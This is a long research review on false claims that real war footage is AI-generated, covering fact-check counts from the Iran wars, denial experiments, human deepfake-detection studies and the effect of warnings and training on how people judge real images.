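The largest study of fact-checks from the June 2025 war, *מיירטים פייקים* ("Intercepting Fakes") by Yasur, Ram and Ring (2025), had no separate code for real videos that people had called AI-generated. It covered 592 checks by 50 organisations in 17 languages and found AI-made content in 20 per cent. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on the study, more than 70 per cent of the false content was real material taken out of context. Coders could mark content as AI-generated, manipulated in other ways, impersonating someone, wholly fabricated or out of context.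 They might have coded a false accusation of AI use as a fabricated claim, but nobody could identify such cases from the totals.

Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation based in Canada, did notice such accusations during that war. When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June 2025, its staff expected the usual old pictures with new captions but found none. According to Factnameh's *The First AI War*, people were instead calling authentic photographs fake, including one of a corpse in rubble that some said came from Syria. Later, a real video showed an Israeli rocket hitting a busy Tehran street and throwing cars into the air, and many people dismissed it as AI-generated propaganda. False accusations may have been a bigger part of Factnameh's work than recycled footage on 13 June, but it published no numbers.

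The counts from 2026 don't show how often real footage was dismissed as AI-generated either. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April, but doesn't break them down by verdict. It does show how quickly people began asking for help. Grok's replies to users on X mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times on 28 February, when the war began, and 214 times on 1 March. The main subject was the school at Minab, and some posts had claimed that its footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. These figures only measure how often Grok cited one organisation, and a user who asks whether a video is real may go on to believe it.

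In March 2026, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) listed at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images, but gave no figure for real images that people had called AI-generated. NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) had catalogued 151 false claims about the war by late August. It lists false accusations that authentic media is AI-generated as one of three main themes and reports that they have become more common, but doesn't give the number of claims in that category. Even that number would count each claim only once, however many people repeated it.

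### What people say about their own doubts

Surveys could supply the last part of the measurement, the share of viewers who disbelieve something real. But most recent surveys ask about AI content in general and rely on people to report their own habits.

YouGov questioned more than 1,000 Americans for ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*. Sixty-one per cent said that several times a week they couldn't tell whether something they came across was AI-generated. Twelve per cent said that when unsure they presumed the content was fake, and 2 per cent presumed it was real. Just over half said they searched for verification, but ZINE doesn't believe them because such searches take so long. ZINE also suggests that people who assume the worst now reject legitimate content as often as fakes. The survey can't support this, because YouGov didn't show respondents any pictures, and some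 of the content they presumed fake was surely fake.

*Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) summarises a CNET survey which found that 72 per cent of American social media users take some step to check whether images and videos are legitimate. Sixty per cent look for visual clues such as strange lighting or distorted hands, but only 25 per cent search for the picture elsewhere and 5 per cent use a detector. Looking for visual clues, the most popular method, misled viewers of Netanyahu's briefing, but the survey doesn't show how often it misleads people.

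In 2025, NewsGuard and YouGov asked Americans about particular images that were AI-generated or misleading. beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims* reports that in August, 35 per cent believed AI-generated pictures and videos that appeared to show Donald Trump, and another 38 per cent were unsure. Because the polls included no authentic images, they could not measure how often people dismiss real ones. The Beam Reports survey in Sudan came closer to measuring this, but it concerned only Hemedti and took place during a well-known rumour about his death.

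### The range the evidence allows

Nobody knows how likely an ordinary authentic war recording is to be publicly called AI-generated. The chance is probably low, because most recordings get little attention, but the existing data can't rule out either one in 1,000 or one in 20. The chance is clearly higher for recordings that become politically important. Within about a month during the 2026 Iran war, people challenged the authenticity of images of the graves at Minab, several of Netanyahu's videos, and photographs of bombed streets in Tehran.

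About one in three of the items suspicious enough to reach WITNESS's experts are authentic and wrongly called AI-generated. When a rumour is strong enough, as it was in Sudan, close to half of the people who have seen a real video may not accept that it is real. Neither figure applies to war footage as a whole.

The trend is a little clearer than the frequency. People on X mentioned AI in their notes about five times as often in early 2026 as in late 2024, and both NewsGuard and WITNESS say that false accusations against real media are increasing. But fakes also increased over the same period, and no one has separated the growth in false accusations from the growth in correct ones.

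## Does calling a genuine video a deepfake work in experiments?

A leader who denies a real recording may keep their supporters because the denial worked, or because the supporters would have stayed anyway. Researchers can test this by showing all participants the same evidence, choosing at random who also reads a denial, and comparing the groups' answers. Few have done this, and the main experiments concern politicians rather than armies.

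### Two ways to deny a scandal

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* names the politicians as the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. Schiff and colleagues chose politicians who no longer held or sought office so that the experiments would not affect an election.

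Some participants then read a denial that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician, while a control group read no response. One version used what Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty, with the politician arguing that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out ..." (quoted by Williamson in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*). People who feel unable to tell what is true may hesitate to punish anyone. The researchers based this version partly on a wartime remark by Bashar al-Assad, who had said "You can forge anything these days" to try to discredit an Amnesty International report.

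In the other version, which used oppositional rallying, the politician blamed opponents for the story and appealed to loyal supporters, who could then treat the scandal as an attack on their side. Schiff and colleagues expected the appeal to uncertainty to work best on independents and the attack on opponents to work best on the politician's own party.

### Denying a written report

Both denials helped politicians when participants had only read about the scandal. The researchers asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and combined the answers into one score. Across four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised this score by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21, each roughly a fifth of the usual spread in people's answers. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of the control group said they would not support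 the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who had read a denial.

The attack on opponents raised support for the politician by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. On average, though, denials moved the opposing party's members only from strongly disagreeing to disagreeing with the idea of supporting the politician.

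The experiments show less clearly whether people stopped believing the scandal. Schiff and colleagues found no significant change in belief in Studies 1, 2 and 4, but they had asked participants whether they believed "the story about the politician", which could have meant either the scandal or the denial. In Study 5 they asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. A single denial reduced the share who believed this by about a fifth, from 44 per cent in the control group to 36 per cent among those who read the appeal to uncertainty and 35 per cent among those who read the attack on opponents.

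Belief in the scandal and support for the politician did not always change together. In Study 2, 42 per cent of the people who believed the politician's denial said it had affected their support, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Yet people who believed the denial were no less likely to believe the scandal. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but Schiff and colleagues also suggest that a denial may win support by making a politician look strong or by showing that the politician shares voters' suspicion of the press.

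Neither denial changed people's trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was already low, since only 23 to 33 per cent of the control groups said they trusted the media, and each participant read only one or two denials.

### Denying a video

In Studies 1 and 4, some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds while others read a transcript of it. The politician then called the clip a deepfake or the written story false. Each study tested both denials against video, and three of these four tests found no significant gain in support. In the fourth, run in November 2022, the denial that attacked opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

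Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the exception. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 per cent in Study 1 to 8 per cent in Study 4. Study 4 also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. Its participants came from a different survey company and paid more attention, with 96 per cent passing both attention checks, compared with 44 per cent in Study 1. The researchers also had not recorded whether the Study 1 participants played the video. Chance is a weaker explanation. When the researchers left out the question about donations, the gain was 0.15 standard deviations, and a gain that large would occur less than once in 100 tests if the denial had no effect.

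On the same measure, the appeal to uncertainty raised support after a video by only 0.06 standard deviations in Study 4. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.17, so the true gain could be zero or as large as the average gain from the same appeal against written reports. The experiments are good evidence that a politician gains less by denying a video than by denying a written story, but they don't show that the gain is zero.

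The wording may also explain part of the difference between video and text. The politician could deny the written story by simply calling it false, but had to call the video a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. That accusation was harder to believe in 2021 than it is now, when anyone can make a video by typing a sentence. Schiff and colleagues suggested in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* that such claims might become more effective as people learn about deepfakes.

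### Apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

In Study 3, which used only written reports, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with two other responses to a scandal, an apology and a plain denial. Politicians who blamed misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. They also got 0.06 standard deviations more than those who issued a plain denial, but that difference was not statistically significant.

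The comparison with a plain denial matters because the liar's dividend is supposed to come from the public's knowledge that fakes exist. If blaming fakes works no better than saying "I never said that", liars may have gained little from that knowledge. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also have become more believable because people now know about fakes. They could not test this without a comparable experiment from an earlier time.

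Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology. The comparisons with silence showed no such difference, so the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press was right.

In Study 2, Schiff and colleagues tested whether a fact-check could undo the effect of a false denial. Some participants read the politician's appeal to uncertainty, then a statement from a supposedly non-partisan fact-checking organisation that had found evidence that the politician made the comments "as originally reported". Compared with silence, the denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, a result on the border of statistical significance. When the fact-check followed, support was 0.01 standard deviations lower than after silence, effectively no difference.

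This is encouraging, but the gain in that experiment was less than half the average across the four experiments, so the fact-check had little to undo. Participants also read the correction straight after the denial, whereas corrections in the war cases took between a few hours and four weeks. The politician in the experiment had no chance to answer the correction, but according to the supplement, real politicians may argue back and drown out fact-checkers. The supplement also shows that fewer than 2 per cent of the participants clicked on the links about spotting fakes that the researchers offered at the end.

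### Two slurred speeches

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) argue that it was too early to conclude that video resists false denials. Participants in the American experiments had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have come across before. Deepfakes had also improved and become better known by the time Grohmann and colleagues ran their experiment in early 2024.

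The researchers showed German participants real clips of American politicians whom few Germans would recognise. The clips showed Dade Phelan, then the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut, slurring their words and pausing as they spoke. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement attributed to the politician that either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. Excluding careless responses left 182 participants, most of them students, with an average age of about 30.

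| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| How manipulated Phelan's video seemed | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| How manipulated Comey's video seemed | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim made both politicians look like better leaders and both videos look more suspicious. After the false claim, the average viewer leaned towards thinking that Phelan's video was manipulated but was roughly undecided about Comey's. The average viewer of Phelan's video was also undecided after reading an apology in which Phelan accepted that the footage was real, so some of the doubt about that video must have come from something other than the deepfake claim.

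The gain in leadership ratings is hard to interpret because Grohmann and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with an apology and included no group in which the politician stayed silent. A politician who apologises admits to the misconduct, which probably makes them look like a worse leader. Averaged over both politicians, the leadership ratings were about 3.0 after an apology and 4.2 after a deepfake claim. That difference could come entirely from the apology lowering ratings compared with silence, entirely from the false claim raising them, or from a mix of the two.

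Grohmann and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference came from people believing that the video was fake. The false claim raised the manipulation rating by 0.94 points, and each extra point on that scale went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. The product is about 0.2 points, or a sixth of the total difference of 1.22. Most of the advantage therefore appeared even among people who held similar views about whether the video was real.

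That estimate is rough. The researchers randomly assigned which reply each participant read, but not who believed that the video was fake. Some participants may have called the video fake because they already thought well of the politician, which would make the estimate too high. The researchers also measured belief with a single question, and an imprecise measure would tend to make the estimate too low.

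Trust in the media did not differ significantly between the two groups. Participants who thought their video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less, but this may be because people who already distrusted the media were more likely to suspect the video.

### When someone else makes the accusation

People who call war footage fake often do not appear in it. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested something closer to this situation with 788 Dutch participants. Everyone watched a real video in which the European Union politician Frans Timmermans promoted the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some then read one of two versions of a fabricated fact-check. One said only that the video contained inaccurate claims. The other called it a deepfake and accused "the climate lobby" of manipulating it to hide the truth.

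Both versions made the video less credible to participants, and the effect lasted at least three days. The accusation also worked when people first read it three days after watching the video. This suggests that an accuser can wait before responding, although a delayed accusation might be weaker against footage that people remember well.

Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, yet it damaged the video's credibility by a similar amount. Hameleers and Marquart think any accusation can make viewers suspicious, as truth-default theory would predict. An accuser may therefore create doubt even if few people fully believe the accusation.

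The results also don't fit a simple account of motivated reasoning. Right after the video, the accusations reduced its credibility most among people who thought climate change was urgent, even though they had the most reason to like it. They may have cared more about accuracy, or people who thought climate change less urgent may already have distrusted Timmermans and believed the video less to begin with.

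Three groups in Hameleers and Marquart's experiment had seen no accusation in the first part, so their ratings of the video should have been about the same, but two of them differed significantly. The group that read the deepfake accusation rated the video significantly lower than two of these three groups did. The accusation probably had a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

Support for the Green Deal did not change significantly after either accusation, probably because people had formed their opinions about climate policy long before they saw the video.

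### Why the results differ

| Experiments with video | Who made the false claim | Compared with | Belief in the video | Wider attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | The politician | Silence | Unclear, because the question was ambiguous | More support in one of four tests |
| Grohmann and colleagues | The politician | An apology | Lower | Higher leadership ratings |
| Hameleers and Marquart | A fabricated fact-check | No accusation | Lower for at least three days | No change in support for the policy |

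Schiff and colleagues and Grohmann and colleagues can both be right about video, because a false claim can work better than an apology without working better than silence. But the use of an apology as the comparison does not fully explain the difference between their results. Schiff and colleagues also compared a false claim with an apology in their Study 3, using text, and found an advantage of only 0.10 standard deviations, while the advantage in the German experiment was about one standard deviation.

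The choice of scandal may explain much of that. A politician who seems drunk at work looks like a bad leader, and Grohmann and colleagues asked about leadership. Schiff and colleagues asked Americans whether they would vote for or give money to politicians who had left politics, and party loyalty limited how much many participants would change their answers. Slurred speech may also be easier to blame on manipulation than a clear, offensive sentence. No experimenter has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

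Greater public awareness of deepfakes may also be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. In November 2022, the month of Schiff and colleagues' last experiments, Hameleers and Marquart submitted an article reporting that an accusation could damage a real video's credibility.

Doubt about a video can also change separately from support for the person or policy in it. Hameleers and Marquart changed people's belief in the video but not their opinion of the policy. Grohmann and colleagues changed opinions of the politicians, but mostly not by making people disbelieve the video. A denial can therefore leave people less sure of what happened even if it fails to protect a politician's reputation.

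### From political scandals to war

None of these experiments used war footage, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether falsely calling a real war video AI-generated makes people disbelieve it. The newest data come from early 2024, before video generators such as Veo 3 existed. The finding most likely to apply to war is that an accusation can make people doubt an unfamiliar video, because Hameleers and Marquart found this, and so did Grohmann and colleagues, who studied different accusers and countries. The effect could be much larger or smaller for war footage.

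Denying an atrocity could be more or less effective than denying an insulting remark, because an atrocity is much more serious. Schiff and colleagues think politicians might gain more by denying worse scandals. People may also be especially eager for a reason to disbelieve that their own army has killed children. But atrocities usually leave more evidence. Participants in these experiments had only a clip or a report and the replies to it, whereas someone who doubted the videos from Bucha could also look at satellite images and read residents' accounts.

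War footage also differs from the clips in these experiments. Viewers of a politician's speech can see and hear the accused politician, and may recognise them. A video of an airstrike usually shows people and a damaged place that the viewer has never seen, and often comes from someone the viewer cannot identify.

Researchers at Swansea University came closer to this situation in a September 2023 mock trial about an airstrike in Yemen. The case was fictional, but the video was real. According to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial*, someone had posted it on Twitter and Bellingcat had verified it. The defence argued that jurors should be wary of a video when nobody could question the person who filmed it. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, reports that the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic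 because they trusted the expert witnesses. They worried little about deepfakes and much more about relying on a video whose maker could not testify.

That result shows that people can accept real war footage when experts explain it and they have time to discuss it. It is weak evidence about viewers on social media, who usually have neither. The mock trial also had no comparison group that heard the defence call the video a deepfake, so it could not measure the effect of that claim.

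In a war, people may hear the same denial many times from officials, state television and anonymous accounts. Repetition could make the denial more familiar and therefore more believable, or it could make the speakers look desperate. Grohmann and colleagues leave open whether a liar's gains would grow with repetition or eventually turn into losses. In Sudan, a single denial by Mubarak Ardol did not convince most of the people who replied to it, while the long campaign about Hemedti's supposed death left many viewers unsure whether genuine videos were real. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that repetition caused the different outcomes.

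A state can also benefit from doubt in ways that a politician's approval rating would not measure. It may only want foreign governments to delay sanctions, or its own soldiers to keep obeying orders. It can make its denial harder to check by blocking journalists from a site, withholding original files and punishing witnesses. But many people already distrust a government at war, and would believe its denials less than the German participants believed two unknown Americans.

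Average changes in opinion may also understate the danger of calling a real video a deepfake, because a claim that persuades almost nobody can still be dangerous if the few people it persuades have weapons. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped to bring about a failed military coup.

Finally, these researchers always supplied the accusation that a video was fake, whereas viewers in a war often come up with it themselves, as they did when Netanyahu appeared to have a sixth finger.

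## Does awareness of fakes make people doubt real images in general?

People who know how good fakes are may become suspicious of images in general, even if nobody has called a particular one fake. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports the most direct test of this, a preregistered experiment with 1,800 participants. They judged images drawn at random from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half the pool was AI-generated and half was authentic, and it was balanced between images favouring Democrats and images favouring Republicans. Participants labelled 58.83 per cent of the images as AI-generated. They correctly identified 81.81 per cent of the AI-generated images but only 64.14 per cent of the authentic ones, so they mistook more than a third of the real photographs for fakes.

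Participants often mistook real photographs for AI-generated ones when the photographs conflicted with their politics, as motivated reasoning would predict. Those more willing to consider evidence against their own beliefs were better at identifying both real and synthetic images. Those who knew more about generative AI were better mainly at identifying synthetic images, so their knowledge did little to keep them from dismissing real ones.

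The images concerned American party politics rather than war, and only about 20 of them were authentic photographs. If those looked odd, the suspicion may partly reflect the choice of pictures. Asking people whether an image is AI-generated also suggests to them that some images are. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which most participants confidently called many of the faces fake, although every face was a photograph of a real person.

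### Discernment and bias

Signal detection theory measures separately how well viewers tell real images from fakes and how ready they are to answer "AI".

The theory assumes that every image seems artificial to the viewer to some degree. AI-generated images seem more artificial on average, but some real images seem more artificial than some AI-generated ones. The viewer answers "AI" whenever an image seems more artificial than a certain cut-off. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of real and AI-generated images, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, shows where the cut-off lies. It is zero when the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, negative when the viewer leans towards "AI", and positive when the viewer leans towards "real".

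Researchers calculate both numbers from H, the share of AI-generated images that viewers call AI, and F, the share of real images that they call AI:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. In the experiment with political images, H was 0.818 and F was 0.359, which give z-values of 0.91 and −0.36. Discernment was therefore about 1.27 and the criterion about −0.27. These figures treat all participants as one viewer, and an average of their individual scores might differ slightly.

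If participants had been just as able to tell the images apart but had not favoured either answer, they would have correctly identified 74 per cent of both the real and the AI-generated images. They would then have rejected 26 per cent of the real photographs rather than 36 per cent. The bias towards answering "AI" therefore explains about 10 percentage points of the error on real photographs, and the difficulty of telling the images apart explains the rest.

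The same calculation shows that if a study reports only accuracy on fakes, a warning can look successful even though it makes people reject more real images. Suppose a warning moves the criterion from −0.27 to −0.8 and leaves discernment unchanged. Viewers would now catch 92 per cent of the fakes instead of 82 per cent, but they would also reject 57 per cent of the real photographs.

When fakes are rarer, a larger share of the images people flag as fake are real. If only 50 of 1,000 political images were AI-generated and people made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, they would correctly flag 41 fakes and wrongly flag 341 real photographs, so about nine in ten flagged images would be real. People might become less suspicious if they saw fewer fakes, but they would first have to notice that fakes were rare.

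### Can people recognise current AI video?

Studies of newer video generators don't find the same bias towards answering "AI". *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each participant watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, nine real and nine that the researchers had generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 per cent of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66 and a practically neutral criterion of 0.024.

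A viewer with those scores would call about 37 per cent of the real clips AI-generated, almost the same share as in the experiment with political images. But these viewers erred because they could barely tell real clips from fakes, not because they were especially suspicious. Reassuring them that most footage is real would make them accept more fakes as well as more real clips.

The average can also be neutral even if some people lean strongly in either direction. Xue and colleagues found considerable variation in the criterion, although some of it must be chance, since each person judged only 18 clips. Overconfident participants tended to answer "human-made", so they erred toward too much belief rather than too much doubt.

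Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) drew a different conclusion from similar results in a smaller experiment. They showed 87 people 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature, half of them AI-generated. Viewers labelled 36 per cent of the real clips and 57 per cent of the AI-generated ones as AI, or about 47 per cent overall, which is a slight lean towards "real". *Synthetic Realities* nevertheless concludes that viewers were biased towards assuming that clips were synthetic. Viewers were much more suspicious of real nature footage, which they recognised as real only 48 per cent of the time.

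War footage appears in only one of these studies. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips in ten categories, including war and armed conflict, natural disasters and public health. They used video generators to produce fake continuations from the first frame of each clip. Twenty reviewers judged the clips without knowing where they came from. The reviewers called real clips "Generated" in 22.8 per cent of judgements and "Uncertain" in 5.3 per cent. They correctly identified 60.3 per cent of the fakes. Overall they leaned towards "real", even though the collection held almost nine fakes for every real clip.

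| Study | What people judged | AI items called AI | Real items called AI | Discernment (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* | Political images | 82% | 36% | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday video | about 62% | about 37% | 0.66 | +0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, historical and nature video | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | +0.09 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis video, including war | 60% | 23% | 1.01 | +0.24 |

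The scores in the first, third and fourth rows are calculated from average answers. An answer of "Uncertain" counts as not calling a clip AI. The rows may differ because of the material, the participants or how the researchers asked the question.

The 22.8 per cent figure covers all ten categories of crisis, so it may not hold for war footage alone. It may also be too low for what people see on social media, because volunteers had already removed clips of poor visual quality, and viewers find such clips less believable. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Is Seeing Believing?* by laying a faint, slightly mistimed copy of the picture over a recorded lecture about viruses, which made viewers find the lecture less credible. The researchers chose this effect because it spoiled the picture without looking like an attempt to deceive.

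### Has suspicion grown?

People doubted real images before the current generators existed, but earlier research often found that they were too trusting. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022. Participants judged faces, voices or news articles, half of them machine-made. In all three countries they tended to answer "human-made", and they were right about faces less than half the time.

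In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

These studies don't establish a trend. Frank and colleagues used portraits from an older kind of image generator, which have little in common with political pictures from social media. To measure a change in suspicion, researchers would need to show the same images to similar people every year. The newer results also differ from one another, so we can't conclude that people have moved from believing too much to doubting too much.

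### Warnings and tips

Experiments with warnings give stronger evidence that awareness can cause doubt, because researchers decide at random who receives the warning. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which warnings made people more likely to think a political video was fake, even when it was real, and did not help them recognise manipulated videos.

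Information about newer AI tools had a similar effect on how people judged news. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) studied 897 Canadian adults, some of whom watched short videos about what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can do. Afterwards these people called more news items false (a change in criterion, in signal detection terms) but were no better at telling true items from false ones.

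Tulin and colleagues explain this with truth-default theory. They cite research in which people questioned the truth of what they heard less than 10 per cent of the time unless something prompted them to. The explainer videos may have been such a prompt, and news reports about AI may have the same effect outside the laboratory. The videos gave no advice on how to recognise a fake, so they gave viewers a reason to doubt without helping them decide what to doubt.

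Practical advice helps a little but doesn't remove the problem. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) gave some of their 1,012 American participants general tips, such as being sceptical of sensational claims, and gave others tips about AI images, such as looking for strange hands and garbled text. All participants then rated how much they believed real headlines with real photographs and false headlines with AI-generated pictures.

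| Average belief, from 0 to 10 | False headlines with AI images | Real headlines with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| General tips | 3.84 | 4.42 |
| Tips about AI images | 3.62 | 4.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in true and false headlines by about half a point each, so they mainly made readers more doubtful overall. The tips about AI images made readers slightly better at telling the two apart, lowering belief in false headlines by 0.73 points, but they also lowered belief in true ones by 0.50.

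The tips for spotting AI images also become less reliable over time, as the search for a sixth finger on Netanyahu's hand showed. Real photographs will still contain badly lettered blankets and hands at awkward angles, which people following the tips can mistake for signs of AI.

None of these experiments focused on war. Guo and colleagues left out political headlines to reduce the influence of participants' existing opinions, but such opinions matter a great deal in a war.

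### Can training improve discernment?

Longer training can help people recognise fakes, but it often makes them reject more real images. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports an experiment with 184 participants in which a short lesson made people better at detecting synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of lesson using answers from 1,112 Americans. The best lesson explained common errors in AI-generated images, with an example of each. It raised accuracy on fakes from 61 to 74 per cent. Accuracy on real images was 80 per cent, compared with 84 per cent among people who had no lesson.

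The researchers concluded that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. But their test was inconclusive, because the margin of error for the illustrated lesson ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. The average answers suggest that this lesson made people somewhat better at telling real images from fake ones (discernment rose from about 1.28 to 1.49) and also more willing to answer "fake" (the criterion fell from 0.35 to 0.09). The second change was not necessarily bad, since people had started out too trusting, but the same lesson could do more harm to people who were already suspicious.

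When Geissler and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, a game in which players looked for errors in AI-generated images significantly lowered their accuracy on real ones. The players had practised only on fakes, but adding real images to the practice is not enough by itself. In the main experiment, another group judged five real and five fake images and learned after each whether they were right, and their accuracy did not improve on either kind.

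Some training seems to help people identify both AI-generated and real images. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), learning from a few examples raised people's accuracy from 42 to 56 per cent on AI-generated images and from 78 to 82 per cent on real ones.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a half-hour lesson for 32 American intelligence analysts raised their accuracy on real images by 14.2 percentage points. The calculation behind this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the lesson, so it doesn't show that training keeps people from dismissing real images.

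Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and another set after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The figure of 14.2 points is one group's improvement minus the other's. Both groups took the same lesson, so the subtraction removes its effect and leaves mainly the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

A better comparison is between analysts who saw a set of images before the lesson and those who saw the same set after it. Averaged over both sets, the published estimates show a gain of about 3 points on real images, from 64 to 67 per cent, and about 8 points on AI-generated ones. This agrees with the researchers' signal detection analysis, in which d′ rose by 0.36 and the criterion moved slightly towards "AI". The lesson therefore improved discernment, mostly on fakes, without visibly harming the analysts' judgement of real images. With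 only 32 analysts, the 3-point gain on real images could easily be due to chance.

Kamali and colleagues included real photographs with compression marks and focus problems in the lesson, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove AI was involved. Knowing this would be useful to anyone who looks at war footage. The experiment can't show whether these photographs affected the results, because all the analysts saw them. The test images were mostly ordinary portraits and group scenes, and the analysts had unlimited time to study them.

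### Repeated images seem more real

Familiarity can make people less suspicious of images. In an experiment described in Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, participants looked at real photographs and AI-generated images. Later they saw some of them again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each showed something real. They found the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether or not AI had made them.

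The effect was stronger among participants who generally doubted images. Tel Aviv University suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. A simpler explanation is that people who give low ratings have more room to raise them.

The experiment tested images in general rather than images of war. If the effect extends to war, a real photograph that newspapers print every day should become easier to believe, and so should a fake that people repost as often. People who share a real photograph to call it fake also repeat it. The repetition could make the photograph more familiar and therefore more credible, but the accusation could make it less credible. The experiment tested repetition without accusations, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

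## How does this harm compare with the harm from fabricated war footage?

A fair comparison has to use the same measures for both harms: how many recordings or fakes there are, how many people see them, how many of those people change their beliefs, what they do as a result, how long the mistake lasts and who is harmed. One harm may be larger on some measures and smaller on others. For example, millions of people may watch a fake video of an explosion and forget it the same day, while an accusation seen by far fewer people may have cost Saeed Ismail donations that his family needed for food.

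### Counting the fakes

Fabrications are easier to count than dismissals. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, a *New York Times* investigation, Thompson and Cardia (2026) identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war. These included fakes of Israelis cowering from explosions in Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead and American warships under attack. The count is a minimum because it covers only the fakes the reporters found, and it excludes reposts.

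Estimates of how many times people viewed fabricated war footage range from millions to hundreds of millions. Thompson and Cardia wrote that the 110 fakes they covered had been seen millions of times, and countless more times in private messaging apps. A CNN report carried by ABC17 News said fakes identified by experts had drawn tens of millions of views in nearly two weeks. The Israeli company Cyabra counted 145 million views in two weeks for content from tens of thousands of mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts, according to *Iran War and AI Fuel Fake Images* (Benson and Novoselsky, 2026). BBC Verify estimated hundreds of millions of views, including views of fabricated satellite images, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*.

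These figures can all be right, because each covers a different set of posts. But one person can account for several views, and someone who watches a clip doesn't necessarily believe it. Cyabra's figure needs particular caution because the company sells disinformation detection, and so gains from alarming figures, and because it is an Israeli firm counting propaganda for Israel's enemy. Outsiders can't check its total without knowing which accounts it included and why. NewsGuard also sells its services, so it has the same commercial interest. By 13 November, Marchl and colleagues had attributed hundreds of millions of views to 169 false claims about the war.

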